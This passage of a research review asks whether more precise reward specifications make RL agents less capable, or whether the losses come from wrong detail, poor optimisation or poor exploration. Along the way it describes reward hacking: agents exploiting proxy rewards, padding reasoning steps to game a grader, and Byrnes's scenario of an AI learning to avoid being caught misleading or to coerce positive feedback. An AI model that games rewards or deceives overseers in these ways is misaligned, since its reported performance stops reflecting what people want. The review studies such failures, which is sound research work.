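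*Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) offers a diagnostic that takes less compute and follows the same order as that of Grams and colleagues. It compares the learned policy's average return with the best 5% of the episodes that the agent generated while training. If the best episodes are much better, the agent found good behaviour but didn't learn it, which suggests that optimisation is the problem. If they are about the same, the agent probably never found anything better. In Berseth's experiments, the best episodes were two to three times as good as the learned policy, and a bonus for exploring raised returns but widened this difference.

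The comparison can mislead in random environments, where some of the best episodes are just lucky. Berseth therefore also tested deterministic games, in which replaying the same actions gives the same score, and still found large differences. If the reward is misspecified, the episodes that score best on it may be bad ones, so the experimenter would have to rescore them on the intended task.

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a stricter way to hold experience fixed. An active agent learns in the usual way, while a passive agent learns only from the active agent's data. In one version, both agents train on the same batches in the same order. Experimenters could adapt this design by training both arms on the same experience, with rewards recalculated under each objective. Exploration could then not explain a difference between the arms. Because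 passive learning is itself difficult, the results would help compare the arms but would not measure what either could achieve.

The last control is a placebo, which is added detail that is true but irrelevant. A prompt might gain a few sentences about the history of the dishwasher, and a reward might gain a fixed bonus that every policy earns in every episode. If the placebo lowers the score as much as the precise version does, the damage comes from the extra text or terms rather than from what the detail rules out. For output formats, a comparable control is a request for the same content in ordinary prose. Trying several placebos is wise because a detail that looks irrelevant may not be. In the road-network problem from Akli and colleagues, a correct limit on road lengths seemed to push the model towards the wrong method.

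### Crossing precision with correctness

Most studies compare only two conditions, which isn't enough to separate the effect of precision from that of correctness. A crossed design has four conditions: vague and correct, precise and correct, vague and wrong, and precise and wrong. The four notes about the fern and the cactus are an example.

Here are four patterns of true performance that an experiment could produce:

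| Pattern | Vague, correct | Precise, correct | Vague, wrong | Precise, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only correctness matters | 70 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Detail helps if right, harms if wrong | 70 | 85 | 50 | 35 |
| Precision costs the same either way | 70 | 55 | 50 | 35 |
| Precision weakens the objective's influence | 70 | 55 | 50 | 60 |

Precision is harmless under the first pattern, so the designer should concentrate on getting the content right. Under the second, whether to add detail depends on how likely that detail is to be right. Supporters of the precision claim need the third pattern, in which a correct objective also loses 15 points when it becomes precise. The fourth looks odd but could easily happen if the learner makes little progress on either precise objective, because it then misses the benefit of the correct one and escapes most of the harm of the wrong one.

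A study that compared only a vague, correct objective with a precise, wrong one would show a drop from 70 to 35 under both the second and third patterns, so its results couldn't establish whether precision had helped or harmed. This is why it is worth running all four conditions, even though that takes twice as many runs.

If the third pattern appears, the experimenters can repeat the two correct conditions with supplied experience. If the precise objective then catches up, poor exploration caused the loss. If it catches up only with a better optimiser or more training, the cause was poor optimisation. If none of these changes helps, the "correct" detail may be forbidding some of the best behaviours, and the experimenters should check whether it was as correct as they thought.

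The vague and precise errors in the experiment should be about equally serious, or a difference in severity will look like an effect of precision. Beyond some point, a precise objective has to forbid some good behaviours, so it can't always be as correct as a vague one. Experimenters who plant errors on purpose can learn what wrong detail does, but they would have to examine real specifications to learn how often designers write it.

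### Rival explanations and routes of effect

Supporters of the precision claim have a good reply to much of this. Suppose some walkers in a group carry heavier rucksacks and arrive later. If the heavy rucksacks all contained a faulty map, the map is a rival explanation, because the weight may not have caused the delay. But if the weight tired the walkers' legs, the tired legs don't refute the claim that heavy rucksacks slow people down, because they are how the weight caused the delay.

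Wrong detail is a separate problem from precision, since the designer could have written just as much detail and got it right. Harder optimisation and reduced exploration, however, can result from precision itself. The robot earns the dishwasher reward less often because the reward is precise, so it learns less. A large exploration gap therefore explains how the loss arose, but the loss still counts against the precise reward. A team with no demonstrations, no way to vary the starting states and no time to improve the algorithm would do better with the vague reward, which yields 70 clean plates compared with 55 for the precise one.

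This reply is strong, but it works only if precision caused the extra difficulty. If the precise arm did badly because it inherited the wrong settings or had larger reward numbers, poor optimisation is a rival explanation after all. Ruling this out requires separate tuning and placebos.

Tighter objectives can also reduce capability through misspecification, if writing more detail leads people to make more mistakes. If each requirement has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a list of 30 requirements has a 45% chance of containing at least one error. That would be a good reason to keep specifications short, but it wouldn't show that learners cope badly with precision, because the errors would come from the people writing the specifications.

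Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear whether a claim is about all learners or about current methods. The dishwasher example refutes the claim that every learner does worse under a tighter objective, because a perfect optimiser scores 95 under the precise reward and 80 under the vague one. The example does support the claim that this robot does worse with this algorithm and this amount of training. If the loss comes from a wrong detail in the objective, that counts against both claims as statements about precision, though it is still a good reason not to use that objective.

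Optimisation and exploration gaps usually reflect limits of current methods. Shang and colleagues' proof covers only policy gradient, and another algorithm might not get stuck. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes a grid called "deep sea", which tests whether an agent can explore far enough ahead. Only one of the agents tested on it scored well, and that agent was designed for efficient exploration. If a precise objective works with that agent but fails with the others, the fault lies with the other agents.

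Newer training methods may shrink the exploration gap in language models too. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) describes a method for models that train on problems with checkable answers. The need to be correct normally limits how much such a model explores, so the method trains a separate explorer, which can be rewarded for novelty, and passes only a filtered selection of its reasoning to the main model. The reported results suggest that this improves training even on a small budget. If a loss from precision disappears under such a method, then precision does not cause that loss in all learners.

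A claim about all learners needs an argument that doesn't depend on the algorithm, and such arguments exist. Suppose a learner is rewarded only when 20 switches are all in the right position. There are 1,048,576 combinations, so even the best learner with no other information needs about 524,000 attempts on average. If the reward instead increases with each correct switch, the same combination is still the best one, but a learner can find it in about 20 attempts by flipping one switch at a time. The goal is equally precise in both cases, so even this unavoidable delay comes from sparse feedback rather than precision.

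## Testing whether the added detail was wrong

Rewarding each correct switch speeds up the search without changing which combination is best. Other added rewards do change which behaviour is best, so a good enough learner will find the wrong one.

Suppose a robot has to walk to a charging station ten steps away. It earns 10 for arriving, which ends the episode. To help it learn, the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step towards the station, but no penalty for stepping back. The discount factor is 0.99. A robot that walks straight to the station earns

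(1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹) + 10 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 9.6 + 9.1 = 18.7

A robot that steps forwards and backwards for ever earns the bonus on every second step:

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3

The best policy under this reward earns slightly more, about 54.1. It walks until the station is one step away and then steps back and forth for ever, never charging its battery.

The designer can fix the reward by adding more detail. With a penalty of 1 for each step away from the station, stepping back and forth earns only about 0.5, while walking straight there still earns 18.7. This is close to potential shaping, which never changes which policies are best. A smaller bonus would also work. With a bonus of b, an agent one step from the station earns 10 + b by arriving and about 49.7b by stepping back and forth. A bonus of 0.20 is therefore harmless, while a bonus of 0.21 makes stepping back and forth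 worth more than arriving, although the two rewards are equally detailed.

With a discount factor of 0.9, even the original bonus is harmless, because stepping back and forth next to the station earns 4.7 and arriving earns 11. The best policy changes at a discount factor of about 0.956, so nobody can tell whether this reward is correct without knowing the discount factor. Published work often omits these details. According to *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), only one of ten publications on self-driving cars thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, time steps and conditions for ending an episode.

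Real agents have made much the same mistake as the robot. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) cite agents that went in circles in several Atari games to keep collecting a small reward, and an agent that learned to hit the ball back and forth in Pong instead of winning the point.

### How often designers add wrong detail

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with training or experience in reinforcement learning about an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. The grid has food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its true performance is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. The participants wrote a reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination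 of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of the participants added other rewards or penalties, and 53% submitted a reward that was wrong for at least some placements of the food and water. Booth and colleagues used value iteration to find the best policy for each reward, so these failures don't come from poor training or exploration.

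One participant chose rewards of −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The best policy under these rewards is to drink water for ever, even though the ranking looks sensible. As a rough calculation, suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the smaller of the two grids used. On a lucky trip, the agent earns 0.3 on each of nine steps to the food, eats for about ten steps at 1 each, and then walks back hungry and thirsty for nine steps at −1 each. The trip earns 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, while staying at the water earns 0.3 per step.

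Most participants (83%) judged how good each state was in itself, and only 30% remarked that rewards add up over time. The back-and-forth bonus comes from the same oversight. Each step towards the station is good in itself, but the robot can repeat it and collect the bonus again.

The mistakes also depended on where the food and water were. When they were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards were correct, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners. A designer who tested only adjacent corners would have missed many of the errors.

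This is good evidence that people add detail they don't need and often get it wrong. It is weaker evidence that longer specifications contain more errors, because every participant chose exactly four numbers. Most of the participants were also students working under time pressure on one toy problem. Designers of real systems have more time, but their tasks are harder and they can rarely compute the best policy.

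Reward designers mostly find their rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* reports that all eight self-driving publications whose authors described their process had adjusted the reward until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. This method tests the reward and the algorithm together, so it can favour a reward that happens to suit one algorithm. In the study by Booth and colleagues, 15 of 22 participants rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's rejected reward led to a total true score of 138,092 with one algorithm, while the submitted reward led to 1,031. So a low score with one algorithm is poor evidence that a reward is wrong.

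Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, ran a similar test on fifteen people, most of whom had no training in AI. Participants watched videos of a robot or a self-driving car doing a task, then wrote objectives to produce the same behaviour. They wrote each objective once as a goal (a list of facts to make true) and once as a reward (a table of scores). An objective was overspecified if it produced the right behaviour but a shorter one would have done so too.

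| | Goals | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and minimal | 4% | 2% |
| Correct but overspecified | 13% | 36% |
| Correct but also allows other behaviours | 0% | 9% |
| Incorrect | 82% | 53% |

The most common mistake with goals was including something that was true only partway through the video. A participant might list "the robot is holding the suitcase" even though the robot puts the suitcase down at the end, which makes the goal impossible to achieve. Wrong additions like this were far more common than omissions. But about three quarters of the correct objectives were also overspecified in both formats.

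Rani and colleagues then changed the videos to highlight the moment when a fact stopped being true. With these, 73% of the goals were correct, compared with 18% before, and every correct goal was still overspecified. The participants seem to have needed better information about the task rather than advice to write less. But only five people took part in the follow-up, and the tasks were simple. The researchers also counted an objective as correct if it reproduced the behaviour in the video, so the study couldn't detect any loss from ruling out better behaviour.

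### What stronger agents do with a wrong reward

Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote nine wrong rewards, or proxies, for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They sorted the errors into three types and trained agents with neural networks of very different sizes. For five of the nine proxies, larger networks led to lower true reward.

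| Type of error | Meaning | Proxies | Proxies that lowered true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | Right considerations, wrong relative importance | 4 | 1 |
| Ontology | A different quantity stands in for the intended one | 4 | 3 |
| Scope | Measurement covers too small an area or time | 1 | 1 |

In one traffic task, the true reward was for short commutes, but the proxy measured average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge onto a highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, but the average commute became much longer because the people on the ramp never reached their destinations.

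This change happened abruptly once the network was big enough, as did the changes in three of the other four harmful cases. Pan and colleagues call these abrupt changes phase transitions. A designer who tested only small agents would have seen the reward work and had little warning of the failure.

The table doesn't estimate how often wrong rewards do harm, because the researchers chose the errors themselves. The count also depends on how they measured capability. One Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. The table counts it as harmless, but when the researchers trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

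Some people might cite these experiments as evidence that tight objectives backfire, but they show the effect of wrong objectives. Two of the harmful proxies actually left things out. One ignored the political cost of COVID restrictions, and the other measured traffic speed only near the merge. A Riverraid proxy that added a penalty for shooting turned out to be mostly harmless, because larger agents shot less but survived longer and scored more points. (Some agents did exploit a bug that kept the plane from moving at all.)

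The diabetes task shows that a reward can be right for one person and wrong for another. The proxy measured the risk to the patient's health, while the true reward favored a lower expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits. Larger networks reduced the health risk but used more insulin, which raised the overall cost. A patient with plenty of money could reasonably consider this an improvement.

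Poor training can't explain results in which the proxy score rises as the true reward falls, because an agent that failed to learn would score badly on the proxy too. Checking that the two scores are correlated isn't enough either, because the correlation was clearly positive in most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, even where the agents exploited the proxy.

These agents were small by today's standards, so we can infer little about current systems from the sizes at which they went wrong. The experimental method is still useful because it holds the reward fixed and varies how well the agent can optimise it.

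### Correcting the detail without removing it

A good way to test whether added detail was wrong is to replace it with correct detail of the same kind. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020) came close to this in *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, using a simulated robot arm that had to lift a block. A neural network estimated the block's position from a camera image, with an average error of about 1.4 centimetres. The arm's dense reward depended on the estimated distance to the block, so the reward was slightly wrong at almost every step.

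The experiment compared the inaccurate dense reward with three alternatives. The first was a sparser reward that gave credit only for touching, grasping and lifting the block. The second, Dense2Sparse, started with the inaccurate dense reward and later switched to the sparser one. The third, called the oracle, used the same dense formula but with the block's true position.

| Reward | Success at lifting the block |
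|---|---|
| Sparser | 60% |
| Dense, estimated position | 65% |
| Dense2Sparse | 99% |
| Dense, true position (oracle) | about 99% |

Both dense rewards used the same formula and gave feedback equally often, but success rose from 65% to about 99% when the positions were accurate. If the rewards were the only difference between the two arms, then most of the loss came from errors in the estimated positions. The paper is slightly unclear about whether the oracle arm also received accurate positions as observations, which could have helped it act as well as learn. But the Dense2Sparse arm used estimated positions throughout and did just as well, so inaccurate observations probably weren't the main problem.

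In a simpler reaching task, the researchers made the estimates worse by turning the camera 5 or 10 degrees from its original angle. With the inaccurate dense reward, total reward fell from roughly 165 to 155 at 5 degrees and 105 at 10 degrees, while with Dense2Sparse it stayed at about 175. The drop grew with the error even though the feedback was equally frequent. All of these results come from only three random seeds per condition, but the differences are large.

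Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) report a similar-looking result in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, but it probably has a different explanation. They trained a simulated two-jointed arm to reach a target quickly and stay there. A dense reward penalised distance from the target and added 1 for each step inside the target. A minimum-time reward gave −1 at each step until the arm reached the target and almost stopped.

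Arms learned faster with the dense reward but behaved better in the end with the minimum-time reward. Those trained on the minimum-time reward reached the target about three times as fast in an easy version of the task and twice as fast in a hard version, and stayed there longer. Results on two real robot arms were in the same direction, though the differences in speed were marginal.

Vasan and colleagues scored every policy on the dense reward. The minimum-time policies roughly matched the dense-trained ones in the easy version and beat them in the hard one. The dense-trained policies in the hard version were therefore not optimal for the reward they were trained on, so at least part of their disadvantage came from poor optimisation or exploration. The added detail may also have been wrong, since Vasan and colleagues warn that dense rewards can bias what an agent learns.

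The dense reward may also have been somewhat misspecified, since it has no term for stopping and the arms trained on it struggled to stop at the target. But an arm can't stay inside a small target for long without nearly stopping, so a perfect optimiser of the dense reward would probably have learned to do it.

The comparison also changed when episodes ended, not just the reward. Minimum-time episodes ended when the arm succeeded, while dense episodes always lasted 1,000 steps. All the agents used the same training settings. The sparse reward isn't always practical either. Vasan and colleagues found that it worked well only if the untrained agent reached the target often enough by chance, and their rule of thumb was ten times in 20,000 steps.

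### Step-level rewards and rubrics for language models

Rewarding a language model for individual steps of reasoning raises the same problem as the walking robot's bonus. Suppose a model gets 10 points for the right answer to a maths problem, plus 1 for each step that a grader accepts. A correct solution in five steps scores 15. Thirty true but useless steps followed by a wrong answer score 30, so the model scores higher by padding.

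Averaging the step scores would remove this incentive, since the correct solution would get 11 and the padded one 1. Both versions of the reward score every step, so they are equally detailed. If a step-level reward makes a model worse, researchers should try a repair like this before concluding that feedback on each step is harmful.

Supporters of simpler rewards can reply that a grader has more chances to make mistakes when it judges every step, just as a designer does when writing a longer list of requirements. If the grader wrongly rejects each valid step with a 5% chance, independently of the others, about 40% of valid ten-step solutions will lose some credit. Rewarding only the final answer requires just one judgement, but a more accurate grader would also reduce these errors.

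A rubric, or list of criteria for scoring an answer, can reward the wrong thing. Suppose a rubric for medical questions gives a point for every possible cause of a symptom that the answer mentions. A model could then score highly by listing thirty causes of a headache, most of them irrelevant. Replacing that criterion with "names the most likely causes and says which are urgent" would correct the rubric without making it shorter.

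The grader can also misapply correct criteria, as in the robot experiment, where the formula was fine but the camera estimates were off. To tell these problems apart, doctors could score the answers with the same rubric and also rate their overall quality. If the doctors' rubric scores rise during training while their ratings of overall quality fall, the rubric is wrong. If only the automatic grader's scores rise, the grader is wrong, and rewriting the rubric may not help.

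Doing this check once, on ordinary answers, isn't enough. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a learned reward can have a low error on its data and still lead to a policy that loses a lot of true reward, mainly because optimisation changes the policy's behaviour and takes it into situations the data didn't cover. The paper also proves that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees a small loss, so this loss too results from error. Pan and colleagues cite a text summarisation model that optimised a learned reward too hard and wrote summaries that people rated as worse.

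*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* makes an argument that doesn't depend on such mistakes. Suppose a hospital considers a missed illness nine times as bad as a false alarm. It could train a model with this preference built in, or it could train the model to give accurate probabilities and then flag anyone whose risk is above 10%. Under certain conditions, the first approach makes the model learn less about who is ill, a loss that the paper calls a "capability tax". If the hospital later changes its mind about false alarms, it can't recover the lost information by moving the threshold.

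This is a serious argument that a more specific objective can reduce capability even when it is right for its original purpose. But it depends on the assumption that building in preferences makes extra information less valuable during training. The paper shows that, for a common method that gives some errors more weight, this assumption can fail if either weight is greater than 1, and the model could then learn more. Any loss of capability therefore depends partly on the scale of the weights, which is unrelated to what the hospital wants.

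The same paper finds that training on human feedback improves a language model's output when the objective is stable and matches what people want. The tax appears when objectives are uncertain or have several dimensions. An objective fixed in advance is partly wrong for a user with different priorities, even if it suited the people who wrote it.

### Byrnes's argument about over-sculpting

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a broader argument against fitting a system closely to its reward. He considers a hypothetical future AI with one learning process that builds its knowledge of the world and another that adjusts its desires to predict reward. The longer the second process runs, the more closely the desires match the reward function, including its errors. If the reward depends on human feedback, for example, the AI could end up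 wanting to force people to give positive feedback.

Byrnes doubts that the obvious remedy, to stop adjusting the desires at some point, would work. It resembles early stopping, a remedy for overfitting in ordinary machine learning that works if a model learns the true pattern before the noise. His concern is that the intended desire may not be the simpler one. An AI might learn "don't get caught being misleading" before it learns "don't be misleading", since people react when they catch it. Stopping early would then preserve the wrong desire. He thinks blocking some changes and allowing others is more promising.

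But stopping early has risks too. The AI's final desires could depend on accidents of what it learned first. A vague concept such as "human flourishing" could also lead to strange choices in situations unlike any the AI has met before. Byrnes considers the second risk the bigger one, and he doesn't claim to have a solution.

Byrnes's argument is best understood as about error. If the reward were right in every situation, fitting it more closely would do no harm. His argument also concerns how hard the system optimises its reward, not how detailed the reward is. Vague rewards have loopholes too, and the walking robot's reward became safe when the designer added a penalty. The AI he worries about is very good at achieving its goals, so he isn't predicting a loss of capability in the usual sense.

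Byrnes could fairly reply that the distinction has little practical value if every reward contains errors. He challenges readers to write down any reward for supporting human well-being, and says he will explain how an AI could exploit it. If he is right, a close fit is always risky for a powerful enough agent, and nobody can remove the risk by correcting one detail at a time. But to show that a precise reward is worse than a vague one, he would also need to show that errors become more numerous or more harmful as detail increases, and he doesn't address that in his argument.

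### Signs that the detail was wrong

The clearest sign that the added detail was wrong is that the score on the specified objective keeps rising with more training or a stronger agent while true performance falls. If both scores stay low, the agent has probably failed to learn. Researchers should record both scores throughout training, because a single measurement at the end can miss the point where they diverge.

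This pattern shows that the specification contains a mistake, but the mistake may not be in the added detail. The vague and precise versions usually share some content, and the mistake could be there. Training an equally strong agent on the vague version helps locate it. If that agent's true performance falls in the same way, the added detail probably isn't the cause.

Researchers can also score each policy on both specifications, as Vasan and colleagues did. If the policy trained on the vague specification scores higher on the precise one, the policy trained on the precise specification hasn't reached its optimum. The researchers then need to look for a training problem, whether or not the added detail is also wrong.

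The most direct test is to correct the suspect detail, keep the specification about as detailed as before and train again. Suppose an agent scores 70 on the intended task under a vague reward, 50 under a precise one and 65 after the correction. The correction recovered 15 of the 20 lost points, so the error probably caused most of the loss, but the remaining 5 points need another explanation. Even the 15 points can't be attributed to the error with certainty, because a correction can also make a reward easier to learn from. For instance, penalizing the walking robot for stepping back closes its loophole but also gives it feedback about which way to go. Where possible, researchers should compute the best policy under the reward before and after the correction. If the two policies are the same, the original detail can't have caused a misspecification gap.

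## Testing whether a correct objective was harder to optimise

Two rewards with the same best policy can give very different results, because a learner has to find that policy from the rewards it collects. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) generated about ten million random rewards for a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal and avoid lava. They call a reward correct if its best policy is the behaviour the designer wants, and only about 5,000 were correct.

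They then trained agents on each correct reward for 10,000 steps and counted the steps on which an agent preferred the right action. The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward for each action in each state (its Q-value) and corrects these estimates during training. The counts varied widely, but none of the variation can be a misspecification gap, because all 5,000 rewards lead to the same behaviour when fully optimised.

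### Adding detail without changing the best policy

Potential-based shaping lets researchers study such differences deliberately. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ gives each state a score, called its potential. EPIC removes this term before comparing two rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding it leaves the best policy unchanged for any choice of Φ.

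If an episode runs through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials in between cancel, because each one is added once and subtracted once. If the term for the last state is zero, shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

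Without the faulty bonus, and with the same discount factor of 0.99, the charging robot earns 9.1 by walking straight to the station from ten steps away and nothing by stepping back and forth forever. If the potential is minus the number of steps to the station, the robot gains about 1 for each step forwards and loses about 1 for each step back. Both totals rise by exactly 10, to 19.1 and 10, so walking straight there is still better by 9.1.

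This only works if the last term vanishes. In an endless task, it does if the discount factor is below 1 and the potential is bounded, because γᴺ shrinks towards zero. In a task that ends, the final state needs a potential of zero. Klassen (2016) explains in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that, without discounting, every policy must also be certain to reach a final state eventually.

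Time limits can easily break these conditions. Suppose the potential is 20 next to the charging station and zero everywhere else, and training cuts each episode off after ten steps. A robot that waits next to the station until time runs out keeps 20 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 18.1, twice what it would earn by arriving. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a remedy by Grzes, which sets the potential to zero at the last step of every episode, wherever the agent is. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) likewise applies the zero rule to episodes that training cuts short.

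Ng and colleagues also prove that no other added reward of this kind is safe in every environment. A different bonus may happen to be harmless, but the designer has to know something about the environment to be sure. The classical guarantee also assumes a potential that stays fixed, while Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that many current systems revise their guidance during training. (Müller and Kudenko cite a proof that the best policy survives a changing potential too.)

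This makes shaping a clean test, because it adds detail to a reward without changing how correct the reward is. If the shaped and unshaped arms of an experiment differ in true performance, the cause must be optimisation or exploration. But shaping only adds terms and makes feedback more frequent. It doesn't rule out any policy that was previously among the best, so it can't show what happens when a designer adds requirements.

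Experimenters could also add a third arm with the potential reversed. The charging robot would then lose about 1 for each step towards the station, although walking there would still be the best policy. The two potentials are equally detailed and correct, and differ only in the direction of their guidance. If both slowed learning by the same amount, the cause would be the added rewards rather than their direction, perhaps because larger rewards make the updates less stable.

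### Why a perfect hint can fail

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a Q-learner with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped one whose initial estimates include the potential. Shaping therefore works like a head start, and how much it helps depends on the learner's initial estimates.

Müller and Kudenko demonstrate this on a 25-by-25 grid. They use the ideal potential, which is the most reward an agent can get from each state onwards. With this potential, the shaped reward is zero for the best action in any state and negative for every worse action, so the agent only has to find the action that scores zero. Even so, agents whose Q-values all started at 1 or at −1 failed to converge within 100,000 steps, while those that started at or very near zero converged quickly.

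If the estimates start at 1, every action at first returns less than its estimate, so the agent has to try them all, perhaps many times. If they start at −1, the first bad action the agent tries can look better than the untried ones, so the agent keeps repeating it. An experimenter who used only one of these starting values could easily blame the reward for poor learning, even if the reward was correct and as helpful as possible.

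Shaping doesn't always speed up learning much. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal gains on a humanoid robot. But the shaped reward terms were much less sensitive to scaling than ordinary ones, which helps when researchers have little time for tuning.

### The action gap

A learner can also struggle because the right action is only slightly better than the wrong one. The action gap in a state is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. If the gap is small, a small error in the agent's value estimates is enough to make it choose wrongly.

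Sowerby and colleagues compared rewards on a chain of 60 states, where the agent starts at one end and must reach the other, with a discount factor of 0.95. One reward gives 1 at the goal. An agent 59 steps away gets 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485 by going straight there and 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.0461 if it wastes a step, so the action gap is only 0.0024. Another reward gives −1 in every state before the goal. Its action gap is 0.0485, and agents learned faster from it.

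Next, the researchers put 19 subgoals along the chain. The agent got −0.7 at each subgoal, −1 in other states and 1 at the goal. This reward is still correct, but agents learned more slowly from it than from the same reward without subgoals. A rough calculation suggests that this is because loitering at a subgoal is almost as good as finishing. At the first subgoal, going straight on is worth about −16.881, and stepping back once first is worth about −16.885. When Sowerby and colleagues instead made the subgoal rewards rise towards the goal, agents learned much faster than with equal subgoals.

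They also tested rewards with a separate value for every state. They designed one to have a large action gap, and its values rise unevenly and stay negative until the goal. They chose another for its near-zero gap, and agents learned much worse with it. Both rewards were fully dense, so density alone doesn't determine how well an agent learns.

The action gap isn't a complete explanation either, because it depends on the scale of the rewards. Raising the goal's reward from 1 to 20 would increase the gap on the chain from 0.0024 to 0.0485. But a Q-learner that starts with estimates of zero and picks the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random moves, would behave exactly as before, because all its estimates would be 20 times as large.

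The step penalty is equivalent to this larger goal reward plus shaping with a constant potential of 20. Each step before the end adds 0.95 × 20 − 20 = −1, and removing the potential at the end cancels the 20 for the goal. Shaping never changes the action gap, because it lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s). So the penalty's advantage on the chain must come from the starting estimates, as Wiewiora's result would suggest, and not from its larger gap. With step penalties, an action the agent has already tried looks worse than an untried one, so the agent searches more widely. The comparisons among subgoal and dense rewards are better evidence for the action gap, since all those rewards lie between −1 and 1 and already penalise most steps.

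### Dense and sparse rewards with the same aim

Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to rotate a crystal into a chosen orientation using only X-ray diffraction images. At step t, the dense reward was

100(d_{t−1} − d_t) / (d₀√t)

where d_t is the angle still separating the crystal from its target and d₀ is the angle at the start. The agent got another 100 for coming within five degrees of the target in time. The sparse reward kept this final 100 but replaced the rest with −1 per step.

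Without the √t and the discounting, the dense rewards would telescope to 100(1 − d_N/d₀), whatever route the agent took. The √t gives early progress more weight, so the two rewards aren't equivalent, but both favour quick alignment. In simulations of a cubic crystal, agents with the sparse reward learned more slowly but reached the same performance towards the end of training. Anyone who had compared them halfway through training could have concluded that the sparse reward produced less capable agents.

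*Policy-Based Bayesian Experimental Design for Non-Differentiable Implicit Models* (Lim, Novoseller and colleagues, 2022) is a closer match. Its agent chooses where to take ten measurements of a signal to locate two hidden sources. The sparse reward, given after the last measurement, is an estimate, g, of the total information gained. The dense reward, given after each measurement, is the increase in g. Since g starts at zero and there is no discounting, the two rewards have the same total in every episode. The dense reward equals the sparse one plus potential-based shaping, with g as the potential until the episode ends.

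Lim and colleagues therefore expected both versions to lead to the same policy, but the sparse agents often failed to converge, while the dense agent learned quickly. The comparison is slightly complicated because g comes from a neural network that trains alongside the agent. A sparse agent that collapses gives that network poor data, which may make the agent's own reward less accurate. Even so, the failure can't come from a difference in the behaviour the two rewards specify.

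In both studies, the more detailed reward was easier to learn from, which is evidence against the claim that more detail generally makes learning harder.

### A case where more requirements help

Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, tested the effect of making a specification stricter. They write tasks in formal logic as a series of legs, such as "reach the middle room, then reach the goal, and stay off the walls". When an agent does badly on a leg, their program, AutoSpec, analyses the agent's attempts and tries up to four kinds of change to the specification. The researchers prove that any path satisfying the new specification also satisfies the original.

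They tested several of these changes separately in simulated buildings:

| Problem | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the target region is a trap | Shrink the target region | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest route is dangerous | Enlarge the area to avoid | 30% | 75% |
| The route is too long to learn in one go | Add a waypoint | 20% | 90% |
| The goal is out of reach from some starting points | Drop those starting points | 40% | 80% |

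In a 100-room building, using AutoSpec with a learning algorithm called DiRL raised the success rate from nearly zero to about 60%. AutoSpec didn't help another algorithm, LSTS, which divided its training among all the legs at once and never completed the later ones. AutoSpec therefore had no successful attempts to learn from.

The waypoint is the clearest example of precision making a correct objective easier to learn. The trap is a less clear example. The full specification was correct, since a trapped agent never finishes the task. But the agent trains on one leg at a time, and the reward for reaching the trapped part of the region was arguably wrong for that leg. The last row is hard to interpret because a score that leaves out hopeless starting points would rise even if the agent behaved the same way.

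In the 100-room tests, AutoSpec also took longer, about 390 seconds compared with 240 for DiRL alone. Extra training probably doesn't explain the improvement, because in randomly generated buildings DiRL alone levelled off at about 20%, while AutoSpec reached about 60%.

The stricter specification is guaranteed not to allow any path that the original ruled out, but it can rule out good paths. For example, agents that learned to avoid the dangerous passage took a longer route. This doesn't matter if the designer cares only about arriving safely, but a designer who also cared about speed would have to check whether the stricter specification had ruled out the best route.

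### How stopping early looks like a loss of capability

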